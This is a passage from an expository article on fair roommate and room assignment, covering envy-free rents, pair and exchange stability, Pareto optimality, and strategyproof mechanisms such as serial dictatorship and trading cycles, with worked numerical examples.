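| ac\|bd | b, by taking a's place | a, by taking b's place |
| ad\|bc | a, by taking c's place | c, by taking a's place |

Rents can help in other cases. Three mutual friends and a fourth student with no friends had no envy-free assignment in two identical double rooms. Suppose each friend values living with another friend at 1 and the total rent is 7. The officer can put two friends in one room and the third friend with the fourth student, then charge the third friend 1 and everyone else 2. Nobody then envies anyone in the other room.

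However, the fourth student pays twice as much as their roommate for the same room. If roommates must pay equal rents, some students will again envy others. To avoid envying the two friends who live together, the third friend must pay at least 1 less than each of them. The fourth student would then pay the same low rent, and the two friends would envy that student for paying less while living with a friend of theirs.

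Suppose utility is additive and any two people value living with each other equally. If an assignment has the highest score, counting each pair of roommates once, then no two people can raise their combined utility by swapping places. Rents can therefore remove the envy between any two people considered alone, but they might not remove it when three or more people envy one another in a cycle.

### Payments between roommates

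Payments between roommates can help prevent blocking pairs. *General Matching Games* (2025) notes that many researchers have studied roommate problems in which the two partners can divide their joint value. In the running example with the pairing ab|cd, if a pays b 0.5 and d pays c 1.5, then a, b and c each have 2.5 and d has 1.5.

Any two of a, b and c have 5 between them now and would have the same joint value if they lived together. Agent d has 4 between them with a, and likewise with b, but d's joint value would be only 3 living with a and 2 living with b. No two people can both gain by moving in together, however they share the money, so the pairing is stable, although no pairing was stable without payments.

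Agent c still envies b, because living with a and receiving 0.5 would be worth 3.5 to c. But to form a blocking pair with a, c would have to offer a at least as much as a has now.

Payments do not always make a stable pairing possible. Suppose six people form two groups of three mutual friends, and everyone must share a double room. Each person values living with a friend at 1 and with anyone else at 0. Any two friends would get a total of 2 by living together, so they would leave their assigned rooms unless their combined value after payments was already at least 2. For this to hold for every pair of friends, each group needs a total of at least 3, or 6 for both groups. But at most two pairs of friends can live together, so the total is at most 4.

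*Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this problem with a market in which people use artificial budgets, instead of money, to buy chances of living with someone. An efficient equilibrium then exists even when no pairing is stable, but it may be a lottery over pairings.

### Treating each pair as one tenant

Chan and colleagues give up on envy-freeness for individuals and treat each pair as a single tenant. A pair's value for a room is the sum of what the room and the roommate are worth to each member. An assignment is room envy-free if no pair would gain in total by moving together into another room and paying its rent. Li and Li explain that the existence of such an assignment follows directly from the result for single rooms, because each pair now counts as one tenant.

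Suppose pair P values rooms 1 and 2 at 10 and 6, pair Q values them at 8 and 7, and the total rent is 12. Putting P in room 1 and Q in room 2 gives a total value of 17, compared with 14 the other way round, so P takes room 1. P will pay up to 4 more for room 1 than for room 2, since it values room 1 at 4 more. Q would rather have room 1 unless it costs at least 1 more than room 2.

| Rent of room 1 | Rent of room 2 | Difference | P's utility | Q's utility |
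|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 5.50 | 1 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| 7.25 | 4.75 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 7.50 | 4.50 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 8.00 | 4.00 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

All four choices are room envy-free. The second is the midpoint of the range, and the third is best for the worse-off pair.

The totals can hide a large difference between roommates. Let P consist of a and b, and Q of c and d, with these individual values:

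| Agent | Room 1 | Room 2 | Present roommate | Value of present place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All other roommate values are 0, so the pairs have the values used above. If roommates split the rent equally at the midpoint, a and b pay 3.625 each, and c and d pay 2.375 each. After rent, a gets 6.375 and b gets −3.625. b envies c, because b would get −1.375 in c's place. c also envies b, because taking b's place would move c from −1.375 to −0.625.

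Splitting the rents differently does not help. Leaving rent aside, b would gain 1 and c would gain 2 if they swapped places, so whichever of them pays at least as much as the other will be envious. The officer cannot improve the total by swapping them, because a and d would lose roommates they value at 5 and 4. The present total of 17 is the greatest possible.

Room envy-freeness also doesn't guarantee good pairs. *Rent Division with Picky Roommates* proves that any choice of pairs can be made room envy-free, provided the officer assigns those pairs to rooms in a way that maximizes total value. This holds even if the roommates in each pair dislike each other.

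### Rents when only the rooms matter

Individual envy-freeness is possible in shared rooms if people do not care who their roommates are. Azrieli and Shmaya (2014), in *Rental harmony with roommates*, prove this for rooms of any capacity, as long as the capacities add up to the number of people. No rent is negative, the rents add up to a fixed total, and the occupants of each room split its rent equally.

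The theorem does not require agents to put a money value on each room. For any list of rents, each agent only has to name one or more favourite rooms. There are three assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one favourite room at any rents.
- If a room is free, it is a favourite of every agent.
- If a room is an agent's favourite at a series of rents that approach some limit, it is also a favourite at the limit.

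An agent's choice between two rooms may depend on the price of a third. Azrieli and Shmaya compare this to buying a car. Someone may buy a mid-range car and keep it for years if the best model is very expensive. If the best model becomes cheaper, the same person may buy a basic car now and upgrade later.

The theorem is easy to picture with two double rooms. All four students want whichever room is free. If the officer starts with room 1 free, then gradually raises its rent and lowers room 2's, there must be a point where both rooms can be filled with people who want them. Suppose the students would pay up to 3, 2, 1 and 0 more for a place in room 1. If it costs 1.50 more, the first two students choose room 1 and the others choose room 2.

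With more rooms, the proof uses sets of rooms. Each set has a region, which consists of all the lists of rents at which enough people to fill the set's rooms have a favourite room in the set.

With three rooms, there are three sets of two rooms: {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. At any rents, suppose each person goes to one of their favourite rooms, even if this overfills some rooms. Each person and each place is then counted in two of the three sets. Since there are as many people as places, at least one set has enough people to fill it, so the three regions together cover all possible rents.

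The same argument works for any balanced collection of sets, meaning that the sets can be given weights so that, for each room, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The K-K-M-S theorem, a covering theorem by Lloyd Shapley, then shows that some list of rents lies in the region of every set made up only of rooms with positive rents. Any set that includes a free room also has enough people, because everyone likes free rooms. Every set of rooms therefore has enough people, which is the condition in Hall's theorem, so the officer can fill every room with people who count it among their favourites.

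The proof does not show how to find the rents, but related methods can approximate them. For single rooms, *Achieving rental harmony with a secretive roommate* (2017) shows that the preferences of all but one housemate are enough to find envy-free rents.

Azrieli and Shmaya consider the assumption about free rooms their most restrictive. The assumption fails if, for example, a good room is worth 100 more to someone than a bad one, because they would rather pay 50 for the good room than have the bad one free. Without this assumption, their method still gives everyone either a favourite room or a free one. In the earlier example with two single rooms, it sets the rents at 12 and 0. The second person gets a free room worth 2 to them, but the other room would be worth 6 to them after the rent of 12.

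The theorem excludes preferences about particular roommates. Azrieli and Shmaya treat a room for seven as seven identical goods rather than one shared space. An agent can say they want room 1 at a certain rent, but not that they want it only if a friend lives there. The proof depends on this exclusion because it counts how many people want each room before anyone has been assigned one.

People could still infer something about their likely neighbours from a room's rent, and the theorem allows them to respond to that. In *Fairness and externalities*, Velez (2016) lets people care about what others receive and proves that envy-free allocations of goods and money exist for many such preferences. But according to Azrieli and Shmaya, an earlier version of this work has only one unit of each good, so nobody shares a room.

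### When only some people have to share

Many flats have both single and shared rooms. *Rent Division with Picky Roommates* considers n rooms and between n and 2n people, with one or two people in each room. Each person has a value for every combination of room and roommate, and for living alone in each room. The group must decide who shares, which room each person or pair gets, and how much each person pays.

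The greedy method from the previous section needs only a small change. The officer stops considering single occupancy when all the remaining rooms must be shared, and stops considering pairs when there is a room for each remaining person. Methods based on set packing fill the empty beds with imaginary roommates. The paper claims that such a method guarantees almost three quarters of the greatest total value, but the claim relies on a result by Cygan that applies only when all sets have the same value.

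The paper also proves that an assignment with the greatest total value may have no envy-free rents. Its example has four people and two identical double rooms. Each row shows how much one person values the others.

| Person | Living with 1 | Living with 2 | Living with 3 | Living with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | – | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | – |

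The greatest total is 28, with 1 and 4 in one room and 2 and 3 in the other. Person 1 would gain 4 by taking 3's place, and person 3 would gain 5 by taking 1's place, so no rents can satisfy both. Choosing an assignment with a lower total would not help. If 1 lives with 2, persons 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping places. If 1 lives with 3, person 1 would gain 6 by taking 2's place, and person 2 would lose nothing by taking 1's.

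The paper therefore looks for rents that are room envy-free and keep individual envy as low as possible. It measures individual envy by a ratio ε. Each person's utility must be at least 1/ε of what they would get by taking another's place and paying that person's rent. If ε is 1, nobody is envious, and if ε is 4, nobody could get more than four times their present utility by taking another's place. The officer can set each person's rent separately or require roommates to pay equal rents.

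This ratio works only if utilities are positive. Someone who has utility −1 and would get −2 elsewhere is not envious, but fails the test at ε = 4, because −1 is less than a quarter of −2.

In simulations with six people, three rooms and random values, the researchers found no assignment with envy-free rents. When they used an exact search for the greatest total value, over half of the solutions had an ε of at most 4, and almost all had an ε of at most 10. About 80% of the time, people did not envy others. Setting separate rents for roommates was about as fair as charging them equal rents. One reason may be that when two people would both gain by swapping places, changing their rents only moves the envy from one to the other.

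These simulations may underestimate how easily envy can be removed in real groups. The simulated values were independent, so person 1 liking person 2 did not make it any more likely that 2 liked 1. Friends who choose to rent together probably have more similar feelings about each other, and symmetric values make envy easier to remove.

### Choosing between apartments

Procaccia and colleagues study a group that must choose an apartment as well as divide its rooms and rent. Every apartment has one room for each person. In their example, two people consider two apartments, each with two identical rooms and a total rent of 300. The first person values either room in apartment 1 at 200 and either room in apartment 2 at 100. The second person has the opposite values.

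The rooms within each apartment are identical, so envy-free rents are 150 each. At these rents, the first person prefers apartment 1 and the second prefers apartment 2. So if rents are envy-free within each apartment, someone will prefer a room in the other apartment whichever one the group chooses.

People are therefore allowed to negotiate their rent. One person agrees to pay more in one apartment and less by the same amount in another, while someone else does the reverse. In the example, the first person could pay 50 more in apartment 1 and 50 less in apartment 2.

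| Apartment | First person's rent | Second person's rent | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Both people are now willing to live in either apartment. A solution is negotiated envy-free if it starts from envy-free rents in every apartment and uses such trades to reach an apartment where everyone is at least as well off as they would be in any other. Such a solution always exists, and a fast algorithm can find one.

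The existence proof first sets the rents so that everyone in an apartment has the same utility, which means that everyone ranks the apartments in the same order. It then raises or lowers each person's rent by an amount that is the same in every apartment, so that the person pays, on average, what they would under the original envy-free rents. This does not change how anyone ranks the apartments, so they still agree on the best one.

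People who agree on an apartment can still envy each other. If the two people choose apartment 1, the first pays 200 and the second pays 100 for identical rooms. Procaccia and colleagues defend this as a compromise, since the first person gets the apartment they like better, but accept that it may still cause discontent.

In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, people care about which room they get but not who they live with, and the whole group moves into whichever apartment it chooses. *Fair Rent Division* (2025) adds new constraints on budgets and rents, but it also gives each person a separate room. Procaccia and colleagues briefly consider splitting the group between smaller apartments, and find that the core can then be empty even with unlimited copies of each apartment.

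Students could negotiate over pairings in the same way, treating each pairing as a different apartment, but they would have to start from envy-free rents for every pairing. In the running example, none of the three pairings has envy-free rents.

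## Mechanisms that reward truthful reporting

The methods described so far use the numbers students write on their forms, and a student who knows how the officer will use them may do better by writing false ones. If the officer maximized total value in the running example, agent c could do better by exaggerating. Chan and colleagues' algorithm has the same weakness. In a six-person example by Leng and Roy, a student gets the room they want by claiming to value it at 6 instead of 4.

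A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by lying. The officer can then tell everyone to answer honestly, and students who understand the rule have no advantage over those who don't. Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own, since an officer who ignores the forms and fills the rooms in alphabetical order gives nobody a reason to lie. It is harder to make good use of the answers without rewarding false ones.

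### Serial dictatorship

Tenants who do not share can choose houses in a fixed order, each taking the best one still available. Economists call this serial dictatorship. Leng and Roy extend it to double rooms. The first student in the queue picks a roommate and a room, and both leave the queue. The next student still in the queue does the same, until the rooms are full.

Nobody can gain by lying, provided the officer sets the order without looking at the forms. What happens before a student's turn depends only on the reports of earlier pickers. At their turn, a truthful student gets the best remaining combination of roommate and room, so lying cannot improve the result. If someone else picks the student first, the student's own report has no effect.

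In the running example, if a goes first, a picks b and leaves c with d. If c goes first, c picks a and leaves b with d.

| First to pick | Pairing | a | b | c | d | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ab\|cd | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| b | ad\|bc | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| c | ac\|bd | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| d | ab\|cd | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If no student is indifferent between two combinations of roommate and room, the result is Pareto optimal. The first picker has a single best combination, so any change that does not hurt them must keep their roommate and room the same. The same is then true of each later picker in turn. The result is also four-person stable. An exchange that benefited everyone in two rooms would benefit whichever of the two pickers chose first, but that picker could already have chosen the new combination.

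Ties in students' preferences can lead to an assignment that is not Pareto optimal. Suppose the first student wants to live with the second, is indifferent between the rooms, and takes East. The second student would prefer West, and the two students left with West would prefer East. If the pairs exchanged rooms, three students would gain and the first would lose nothing.

The officer could avoid this by not making anyone commit too early. The officer would start with all possible assignments, keep those the first student likes best, then keep those the second student likes best among the ones left, and so on through the queue. This is still strategyproof, and the result is Pareto optimal even with ties. However, it can be very slow. If some assignment gives everyone both a friend and a room they like, the procedure has to find one, and a fast way to do that would also quickly solve the NP-complete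 problem of dividing a group into threes in which everyone is friends.

### The people who do not get to choose

In a dormitory with 100 double rooms, 100 students pick and the other 100 have no say. Leng and Roy acknowledge that this treats people unequally and can leave those at the back of the queue with a roommate or room they dislike.

Drawing the order at random gives everyone the same chance of going first. In *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) describe this method for objects that people do not share and call it efficient, fair and incentive-compatible. It remains strategyproof for shared rooms, because nobody can gain by lying, whatever the order.

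The random draw still leaves the agents with unequal results. In the running example, it produces ab|cd half the time and each of the other pairings a quarter of the time. On average, a and d get 2.25, b gets 2 and c gets 1.75. Agent d does as well as anyone, although the other three all rank d last. Agent c is the favourite of both b and d, so either of them picks c if they go first, but c would rather live with a. Being popular therefore makes c worse off, and c's average is below the proportional share of 2.

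According to Nicolò and colleagues, *Allocating group housing* (Burkett, Flanagan and Griffith, 2018) analyses two versions of random serial dictatorship for pairs of roommates who care which room they get and who they share it with.

Serial dictatorship can also leave many people wanting to exchange places. When c goes first in the running example, a and d would both gain by swapping. Leng and Roy prove that with n rooms, at most n² − n pairs of people want to exchange, which for 100 rooms is 9,900 of the 19,800 pairs who live apart. For any two rooms, the person who picked first does not want to move to the other room. Only that person's roommate could want to exchange with either person in the other room, so at most two pairs want to exchange between any two rooms.

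Leng and Roy show that this limit is exact. In their example, six students share three identical rooms, and the first student picks the second as a roommate. The second student likes the first least, but the other four like the first best, so the second would swap places with any of those four, and all of them would accept.

*Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) shows that the options for a less one-sided rule are limited. When people are matched as roommates without being assigned rooms, and everyone ranks the others strictly, a rule is both Pareto optimal and group strategyproof only if it is a sequential dictatorship. Group strategyproof means that no group can gain by misreporting together. In a sequential dictatorship, earlier picks may determine who picks next, but someone always chooses a roommate without needing that person's consent. The theorem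 does not exclude other Pareto optimal rules that groups could manipulate but individuals could not.

### The conflict with two-person stability

Leng and Roy prove that no strategyproof rule can always choose a two-person stable assignment when one exists.

Their proof uses the running example, where ab|cd and ad|bc are the only two-person stable pairings. The rule must choose one of them, and either choice gives someone a reason to lie.

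| The rule chooses | Who lies | True ranking | False ranking | Only stable pairing after the lie | Liar's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | b | c, a, d | c, d, a | ad\|bc | From 2 to 3 |
| ad\|bc | d | c, a, b | c, b, a | ab\|cd | From 2 to 3 |

Suppose the rule chooses ab|cd, and b claims to prefer d to a. Agents b and c now both appear to want to exchange places, since b would get d and c would get a. This makes ab|cd unstable. The pairing ad|bc is still stable, and ac|bd is still unstable because a and d want to exchange places. The rule must therefore choose ad|bc, which gives b their favourite roommate.

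If the rule chooses ad|bc instead, d can claim to prefer b to a. Agents c and d then appear to want to swap places, because c would get a and d would get b. Only ab|cd is now stable, and it gives d their favourite roommate, c.

Tossing a coin between the two stable pairings does not help, because agents b and d could then each lie to make their preferred pairing certain.

The conflict may also arise when friendships are mutual and all values are yes-or-no. Repeated exchanges then always lead to a two-person stable assignment, and students can lie only about the rooms. In an example by Leng and Roy, a student gains by hiding that they like a certain room. The lie prevents an early exchange that would give the student only that room, and a later exchange gives them both a room they like and a friend. Leng and Roy show that the method is not strategyproof if the officer uses a fixed order of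 students to decide which exchange comes first. They conjecture that no other way of deciding would make it strategyproof.

### Why trading cycles stop working

Top trading cycles is another strategyproof method for people who do not share, and it starts from the houses they already have. Each tenant points to the owner of the house they like best, who may be themselves. If we follow these choices from tenant to tenant, we eventually return to someone we have already passed, so there is always a ring. Everyone in the ring takes the house they are pointing to and leaves, and the remaining tenants repeat the process.

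A tenant cannot gain by lying because they cannot break up a ring that does not include them. They therefore cannot get any house assigned in an earlier ring, and telling the truth gets them the best of the houses that remain.

This argument depends on people leaving with their new houses. A student who takes a place in a shared room also gets a roommate, who may want to trade later. If the roommate leaves too, they lose the chance to trade, but if they stay, their later trade may change the student's new place.

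Leng and Roy first try a procedure in which students remain after trading. Each student points to the person whose place they would most like to take, and when the pointing forms a ring, the officer moves each student in it to the place they chose. In the earlier example with e, f, g and h, where each student's favourite likes that student least, the trades go on forever.

Leng and Roy then introduce a contract under which a student may point to the person whose place they want most only if that person's roommate would like the student at least as much as their current roommate. They argue that every trade then raises the total value, because the traders gain and the roommates they leave behind are no worse off. If so, the process must end.

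However, their proof does not account for rings that contain two roommates. Suppose p lives with q, s lives with t, the two rooms are identical, and everyone likes their current roommate least.

| Agent | Roommate worth 3 | Roommate worth 2 | Roommate worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | t | s | q |
| q | s | t | p |
| s | p | q | t |
| t | q | p | s |

Agent p wants s's place, s wants q's, q wants t's, and t wants p's. Each one's prospective roommate approves, so the four form a ring. When they all move, p and q simply swap rooms with s and t. Everyone still has the same roommate, so nobody has gained and the same ring forms again. The method therefore needs an extra rule for such rings. If only p and s had swapped places, all four would have been better off.

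Even when the trading ends, the contract version is not Pareto optimal. In one of Leng and Roy's examples, two pairs of happy roommates would each prefer the other pair's room. Everyone would go from 10 to 12 if the pairs exchanged rooms, but nobody wants to move without their roommate, so no trade happens.

The contract version can also miss exchanges that would benefit everyone in two rooms. In another example, six students share three rooms, and four of them most want the same place, next to a popular student in the best room. The student who has that place will not trade, so no ring forms. Two of the four could swap places and make themselves and both their roommates better off, but neither points to the other.

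Leng and Roy's second version deals with this by temporarily removing anyone who points to nobody. The others then point to the best place among those who remain, and everyone removed returns after a trade. If the process ends, the result is four-person stable, but it is still not always Pareto optimal, because the two happy pairs still do not exchange rooms.

The second version is not strategyproof either. In a ten-person example, two roommates belong to different rings, and carrying out the trades in one ring destroys the other. Whichever ring the officer carries out first, the roommate in that ring gets 20 but would get 22 if the other ring went first. That roommate can therefore gain by lying to keep their own ring from forming. Leng and Roy leave open whether some other version of trading cycles could be strategyproof and Pareto optimal.

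### How much total value truthfulness costs

Serial dictatorship does not guarantee two-person stability, and its total value can also be very low. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* shows that if students can report any non-negative numbers, no strategyproof mechanism can guarantee any fixed positive fraction of the greatest total value.

To see why, suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 share two identical double rooms. Agent 1 assigns a value of 1 to living with agent 2, as does agent 2 to living with agent 3, agent 3 to living with agent 4, and agent 4 to living with agent 1. All other values are 0. The pairings 12|34 and 14|23 each have a total value of 2, and 13|24 has a total value of 0, so a rule that guarantees a positive fraction of the maximum total value must choose one of the first two.

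If it chooses 12|34, agent 2 gets 0. Agent 2 can then claim to value agent 3 at 1,000, which makes 14|23 appear to be worth 1,001, while neither of the other pairings is worth more than 2. A rule that guarantees even 1% of the maximum must switch to 14|23, and agent 2 gains. A larger lie works against any smaller guarantee. If the rule chooses 14|23 at the start, agent 1 can use the same trick to live with agent 2. (For Leontief utility, the argument works if everyone also values both rooms at a very high number.)

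An officer can do slightly better by ignoring the forms and assigning students at random, which is strategyproof. With 200 students, each has a 1 in 199 chance of living with any particular person, so if utility is additive, the average total is at least 1/199 of the maximum. This fraction shrinks as the dormitory grows.

The lie in this example requires reporting very large numbers, which a form with only yes-or-no questions does not allow. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* shows that even when values are binary in this way and utility is additive, a strategyproof mechanism cannot guarantee more than two thirds of the maximum.

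A small example proves this limit. Agents 1, 2 and 3 like only East, while agent 4 likes nothing. The greatest total is 2, so a rule that guarantees more than two thirds of it must put two of the three in East. Suppose the rule leaves out agent 3, who then claims to like agents 1 and 2 as well. According to the reports, putting agent 3 in East with either of them is now worth 3, and every other assignment is worth at most 2. The rule must therefore put agent 3 in East, so agent 3 gains by lying. Whichever of the three the rule leaves out can do the same.

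If friendships must be mutual, agents can lie only about the rooms, and the limit rises to three quarters. Suppose agent 3 likes East and is friends with agents 1 and 2, and there are no other friendships or liked rooms. The best total is 3, with agent 3 in East and one of the two friends as a roommate. If the rule chooses agent 1, agent 2 can claim to like East too. Putting agents 2 and 3 in East would then appear to be worth 4, while no other assignment would appear to be worth more than 3.

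### When a placement is either good or bad

Under binary Leontief utility, a student gets 1 from a room they like with a roommate they like, and 0 from anything else. In this case, a strategyproof mechanism can reach the full maximum.

*Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* proves this with a mechanism called Welfare Set Reduction. The officer lists every assignment with the greatest total value, then goes through the students in a fixed order. If any assignment still on the list gives the next student a value of 1, the officer crosses off those that give that student 0. At the end, the officer chooses any assignment that is left.

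Suppose agents 1 and 2 each want to live with agent 3 in East, and 3 would be happy there with either of them. Nobody would be happy with any other placement. The two best assignments put 3 in East with either 1 or 2, and each has a total value of 2. If agent 2 comes before agent 1 in the order, the officer keeps only the assignment with 2 and 3 in East. Agent 1 gets 0, but cannot raise the other assignment's total by misreporting, having already reported the highest possible value for it.

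The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a student who reports truthfully gets 0 from the chosen assignment X but would get 1 from assignment Y. Their reported utility is already the highest possible for Y and the lowest possible for X, so any lie leaves X at least as far ahead of Y as before. This is true whether X was ahead because it had a higher total or because the fixed order favoured it.

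Under binary additive utility, this proof fails because a student's utility can be 0, 1 or 2. In the example with three students who all like East, a place there was worth 1 to agent 3, but agent 3 could make it look like 2 by also claiming to like their roommate.

*Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* notes that the result holds whenever each student's utility for every assignment is 0 or 1, so the reasons behind a student's preferences don't matter. An officer could therefore ask students to mark each combination of room and roommate as acceptable or unacceptable. A student could, for example, accept a smoker in a room with a balcony but not in one without. The mechanism would put as many students as possible in acceptable placements, and students would gain nothing by lying. However, it would not distinguish a student's favourite placement from one they only just accept.

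Listing all the best assignments is impractical even for a small dormitory. *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* gives a quicker version, the Precedence-Based Search Mechanism, which also goes through the students in a fixed order. For double rooms, the officer could also use the table described earlier for exact search. Each good placement would count as 1 plus a bonus of 1/2 for the first student in the order, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The bonuses add up to less than 1, so they only break ties between assignments with the same number of good placements. Like the original search, this works for ten rooms but is too slow for a large dormitory.

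### Fast mechanisms with weaker guarantees

*Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms* shows that, for larger dormitories, fast strategyproof mechanisms can guarantee one third of the maximum with binary Leontief utility and one seventh with binary additive utility.

Choosing the most valuable triple first is one way to guarantee a third under Leontief utility. The officer first takes triples in which both students are happy, then those in which one is, and breaks ties by a fixed list. A student who would otherwise get 0 cannot gain by lying, because denying that they like a good placement can only make the officer consider it later, and claiming to like a bad one can only make the officer more likely to choose it.

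For additive utility, serial dictatorship needs a small change. Suppose agents 2 and 3 like each other, and nobody likes anyone else or either room. Putting agents 2 and 3 together gives a total utility of 2. If agent 1 goes first and happens to pick agent 2 as a roommate, the total is 0.

The officer can prevent this by skipping anyone who likes none of the remaining people or rooms. Others can still pick these students as roommates. Skipping them does not make them worse off, because they do not like any of the places they could still get. In the example, the officer skips agent 1, and agent 2 then picks agent 3.

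To see why this guarantees a seventh of the maximum, break a best assignment into single points, each of which comes from one student liking their roommate or their room. When i picks j and room r, the points that become impossible are:

- up to two points that belong to i and two that belong to j;
- up to one point each from the people who would have lived with i and j;
- up to two points from the people who would have lived in r.

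Each pick therefore loses at most eight points. If the pick gives i a utility of 2, that is at most four points lost for each point gained. If it gives i only 1, then i had at most one point still available, since i would otherwise have picked the roommate and room worth 2. The loss is then at most seven points for the one gained. Skipping a student loses nothing, because none of that student's points are still available. The final total is therefore at least a seventh of the maximum. With mutual friendships, the guarantee improves to a sixth.

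The officer should break a picker's ties without looking at what potential roommates have reported, because favouring roommates who like the picker would reward lying. Suppose agent 1 picks first and likes East and agents 2 and 3, who both like agent 1. The officer breaks the remaining tie in favour of agent 2, who gets a utility of 1 from living with agent 1 in East. But agent 2 also likes agent 4 and West. By claiming not to like agent 1, agent 2 can make agent 1 pick agent 3, and then get a utility of 2 by living with agent 4 in West.

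These fast mechanisms guarantee much less than the best known upper limits, which are two thirds of the maximum for additive utility and the full maximum for Leontief utility.

### When friendships are public

Nicolò and colleagues combine truthful reporting with a form of stability by limiting what people can lie about. In their model of teachers who share classes, friendships are public, and the members of each circle of friends rank the classes in the same order. Only the teacher knows how far down this order they still consider a class good, and whether they would rather share a bad class with a friend or a good class with someone who is not a friend.

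Their method, the minimum demand priority algorithm, handles one circle at a time. If a circle has an odd number of members, the officer sets the last one aside until the end. The officer then looks for the class that the fewest unassigned members like, ignoring classes that nobody likes. If at least two members like it, the two with the highest priority get it. If only one does, that teacher holds it provisionally until the officer finds another class that only one remaining teacher likes. The two teachers then share the second class, and the first class becomes available again.

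Suppose a circle has four teachers. Teachers 1 and 2 like only class x, teacher 3 likes x and y, and teacher 4 likes x, y and z. Only teacher 4 likes z, so teacher 4 holds it for now. Of the remaining teachers, only teacher 3 likes y, so teacher 4 moves from z to share y with teacher 3. Teachers 1 and 2 then share x, and everyone has a friend and a good class. If the officer had first given x to teachers 3 and 4, teachers 1 and 2 would have had no good class.

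Nicolò and colleagues prove that this method is strategyproof and that its result is in the core. In their version of the core, no group of teachers can make every member better off by rearranging themselves among unassigned classes and classes whose two teachers are both in the group. The result is in the core whether teachers care more about the partner or the class, so the officer does not need to know which.

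The guarantee depends on strict assumptions about preferences. They show that the core can be empty if teachers' views of a class depend on their partner, if teachers distinguish between strangers and enemies, or if friends disagree about which classes are good. In one example, each of three friends likes two classes that neither of the others likes. One of the three must work with an outsider. Of the two who work together, at least one has a bad class, and that teacher would gain by joining the third friend in a good class that is still free.

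## Which guarantees can be given together

Nicolò and colleagues guarantee both truthful reports and stability by restricting which preferences people can have and what they can lie about. An officer who can trust people's reports does not need those restrictions, but some of the other guarantees still conflict.

### Guarantees that imply others

In double rooms, every envy-free assignment is two-person stable. Every two-person stable assignment is also four-person stable, because an exchange that benefits all four occupants also benefits the two who move.

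Leng and Roy prove that a Pareto optimal assignment is also four-person stable. An exchange that helped all four occupants would not move anyone else, so it would help some people and hurt nobody, which Pareto optimality rules out.

Envy-freeness also rules out swaps in which one agent pays the other to move. McKay and colleagues call this straightforward, since neither agent would gain from the swap and so neither has a reason to pay for it.

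None of these implications holds in reverse. Two-person stability and Pareto optimality do not imply each other. In the running example, ac|bd is Pareto optimal, but a and d want to swap. In the example where b and c are the only friends among four people, ab|cd is two-person stable, but putting b and c together would help both and hurt nobody.

### Stability and Pareto optimality

Leng and Roy remark that neither the absence of blocking pairs nor exchange stability is compatible with Pareto optimality. The claim about blocking pairs needs qualification.

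If the rooms are identical and nobody ranks two people equally, every pairing without a blocking pair is Pareto optimal. Suppose another pairing helped agent i and hurt nobody. Agent i's new roommate j would also have a new roommate, and since j is no worse off and doesn't rank the two roommates equally, j must be better off. Agents i and j would then prefer each other to their original roommates, which makes them a blocking pair in the original pairing.

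This argument fails when preferences can include ties. Suppose a wants to live with b, and nobody else cares who they live with. The pairing ac|bd has no blocking pair, because b would gain nothing by joining a. But ab|cd is better for a and no worse for anyone else.

The officer can still have both guarantees here by starting from a pairing without blocking pairs and making changes that help someone and hurt nobody until the pairing is Pareto optimal. These changes never create a blocking pair. Everyone is at least as well off as before, so any pair that blocks the new pairing would also have blocked the old one. The same is true of the core when the rooms are larger and identical.

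If the rooms differ but blocking pairs are defined only by preferences over roommates, two pairs of happy roommates may each prefer the other pair's room. They can swap rooms without creating a blocking pair, because no one's roommate changes.

Exchange stability conflicts with Pareto optimality more seriously. Even without ties, a pairing can be stable against swaps between two people when everyone would prefer another pairing. Suppose 1 lives with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. Agents 2 and 3 are each other's favourites, as are 4 and 5, and 6 and 1. Everyone ranks their present roommate second. Agent 2 could live with 3 by swapping places with 4, but 4 would then live with 1, whom 4 likes less than 3. Every other two-person swap would also leave someone worse off, yet all six could live with their favourites.

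With ties, the only two-person stable pairing may fail to be Pareto optimal. In this example, the rooms are identical. Agent a values b at 0, c at 1 and d at 2, while b values a at 0, d at 1 and c at 2. Agent c values b at 0 and both a and d at 1, while d values a at 0 and both b and c at 1.

| Pairing | a | b | c | d | Who would swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
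| ac\|bd | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | a and b |
| ad\|bc | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | c and d |

Only ab|cd is two-person stable, but ac|bd is better for a and b and no worse for c and d, so the officer must give up either two-person stability or Pareto efficiency.

Symmetric values remove this conflict when the rooms are identical, because a pairing without blocking pairs is then also two-person stable. Suppose a lives with b, c lives with d, and a and c both want to swap places. Then a prefers d to b, so d cannot prefer a to c, or a and d would be a blocking pair. Since values are symmetric, the pair cd must have a higher value than ab. The same argument for c and b shows that ab has a higher value than cd, which is a contradiction.

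*On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (2022) studies groups whose members all get the same utility, as two roommates with symmetric values do. Its method suits identical double rooms. The officer makes as many pairs as possible at the highest value, then as many as possible at the next highest among the people left, and so on. The people paired first cannot do better, and nobody else can get the highest value without taking it from someone who has it. The result is Pareto optimal and has no blocking pair, so by the argument above it is also two-person stable.

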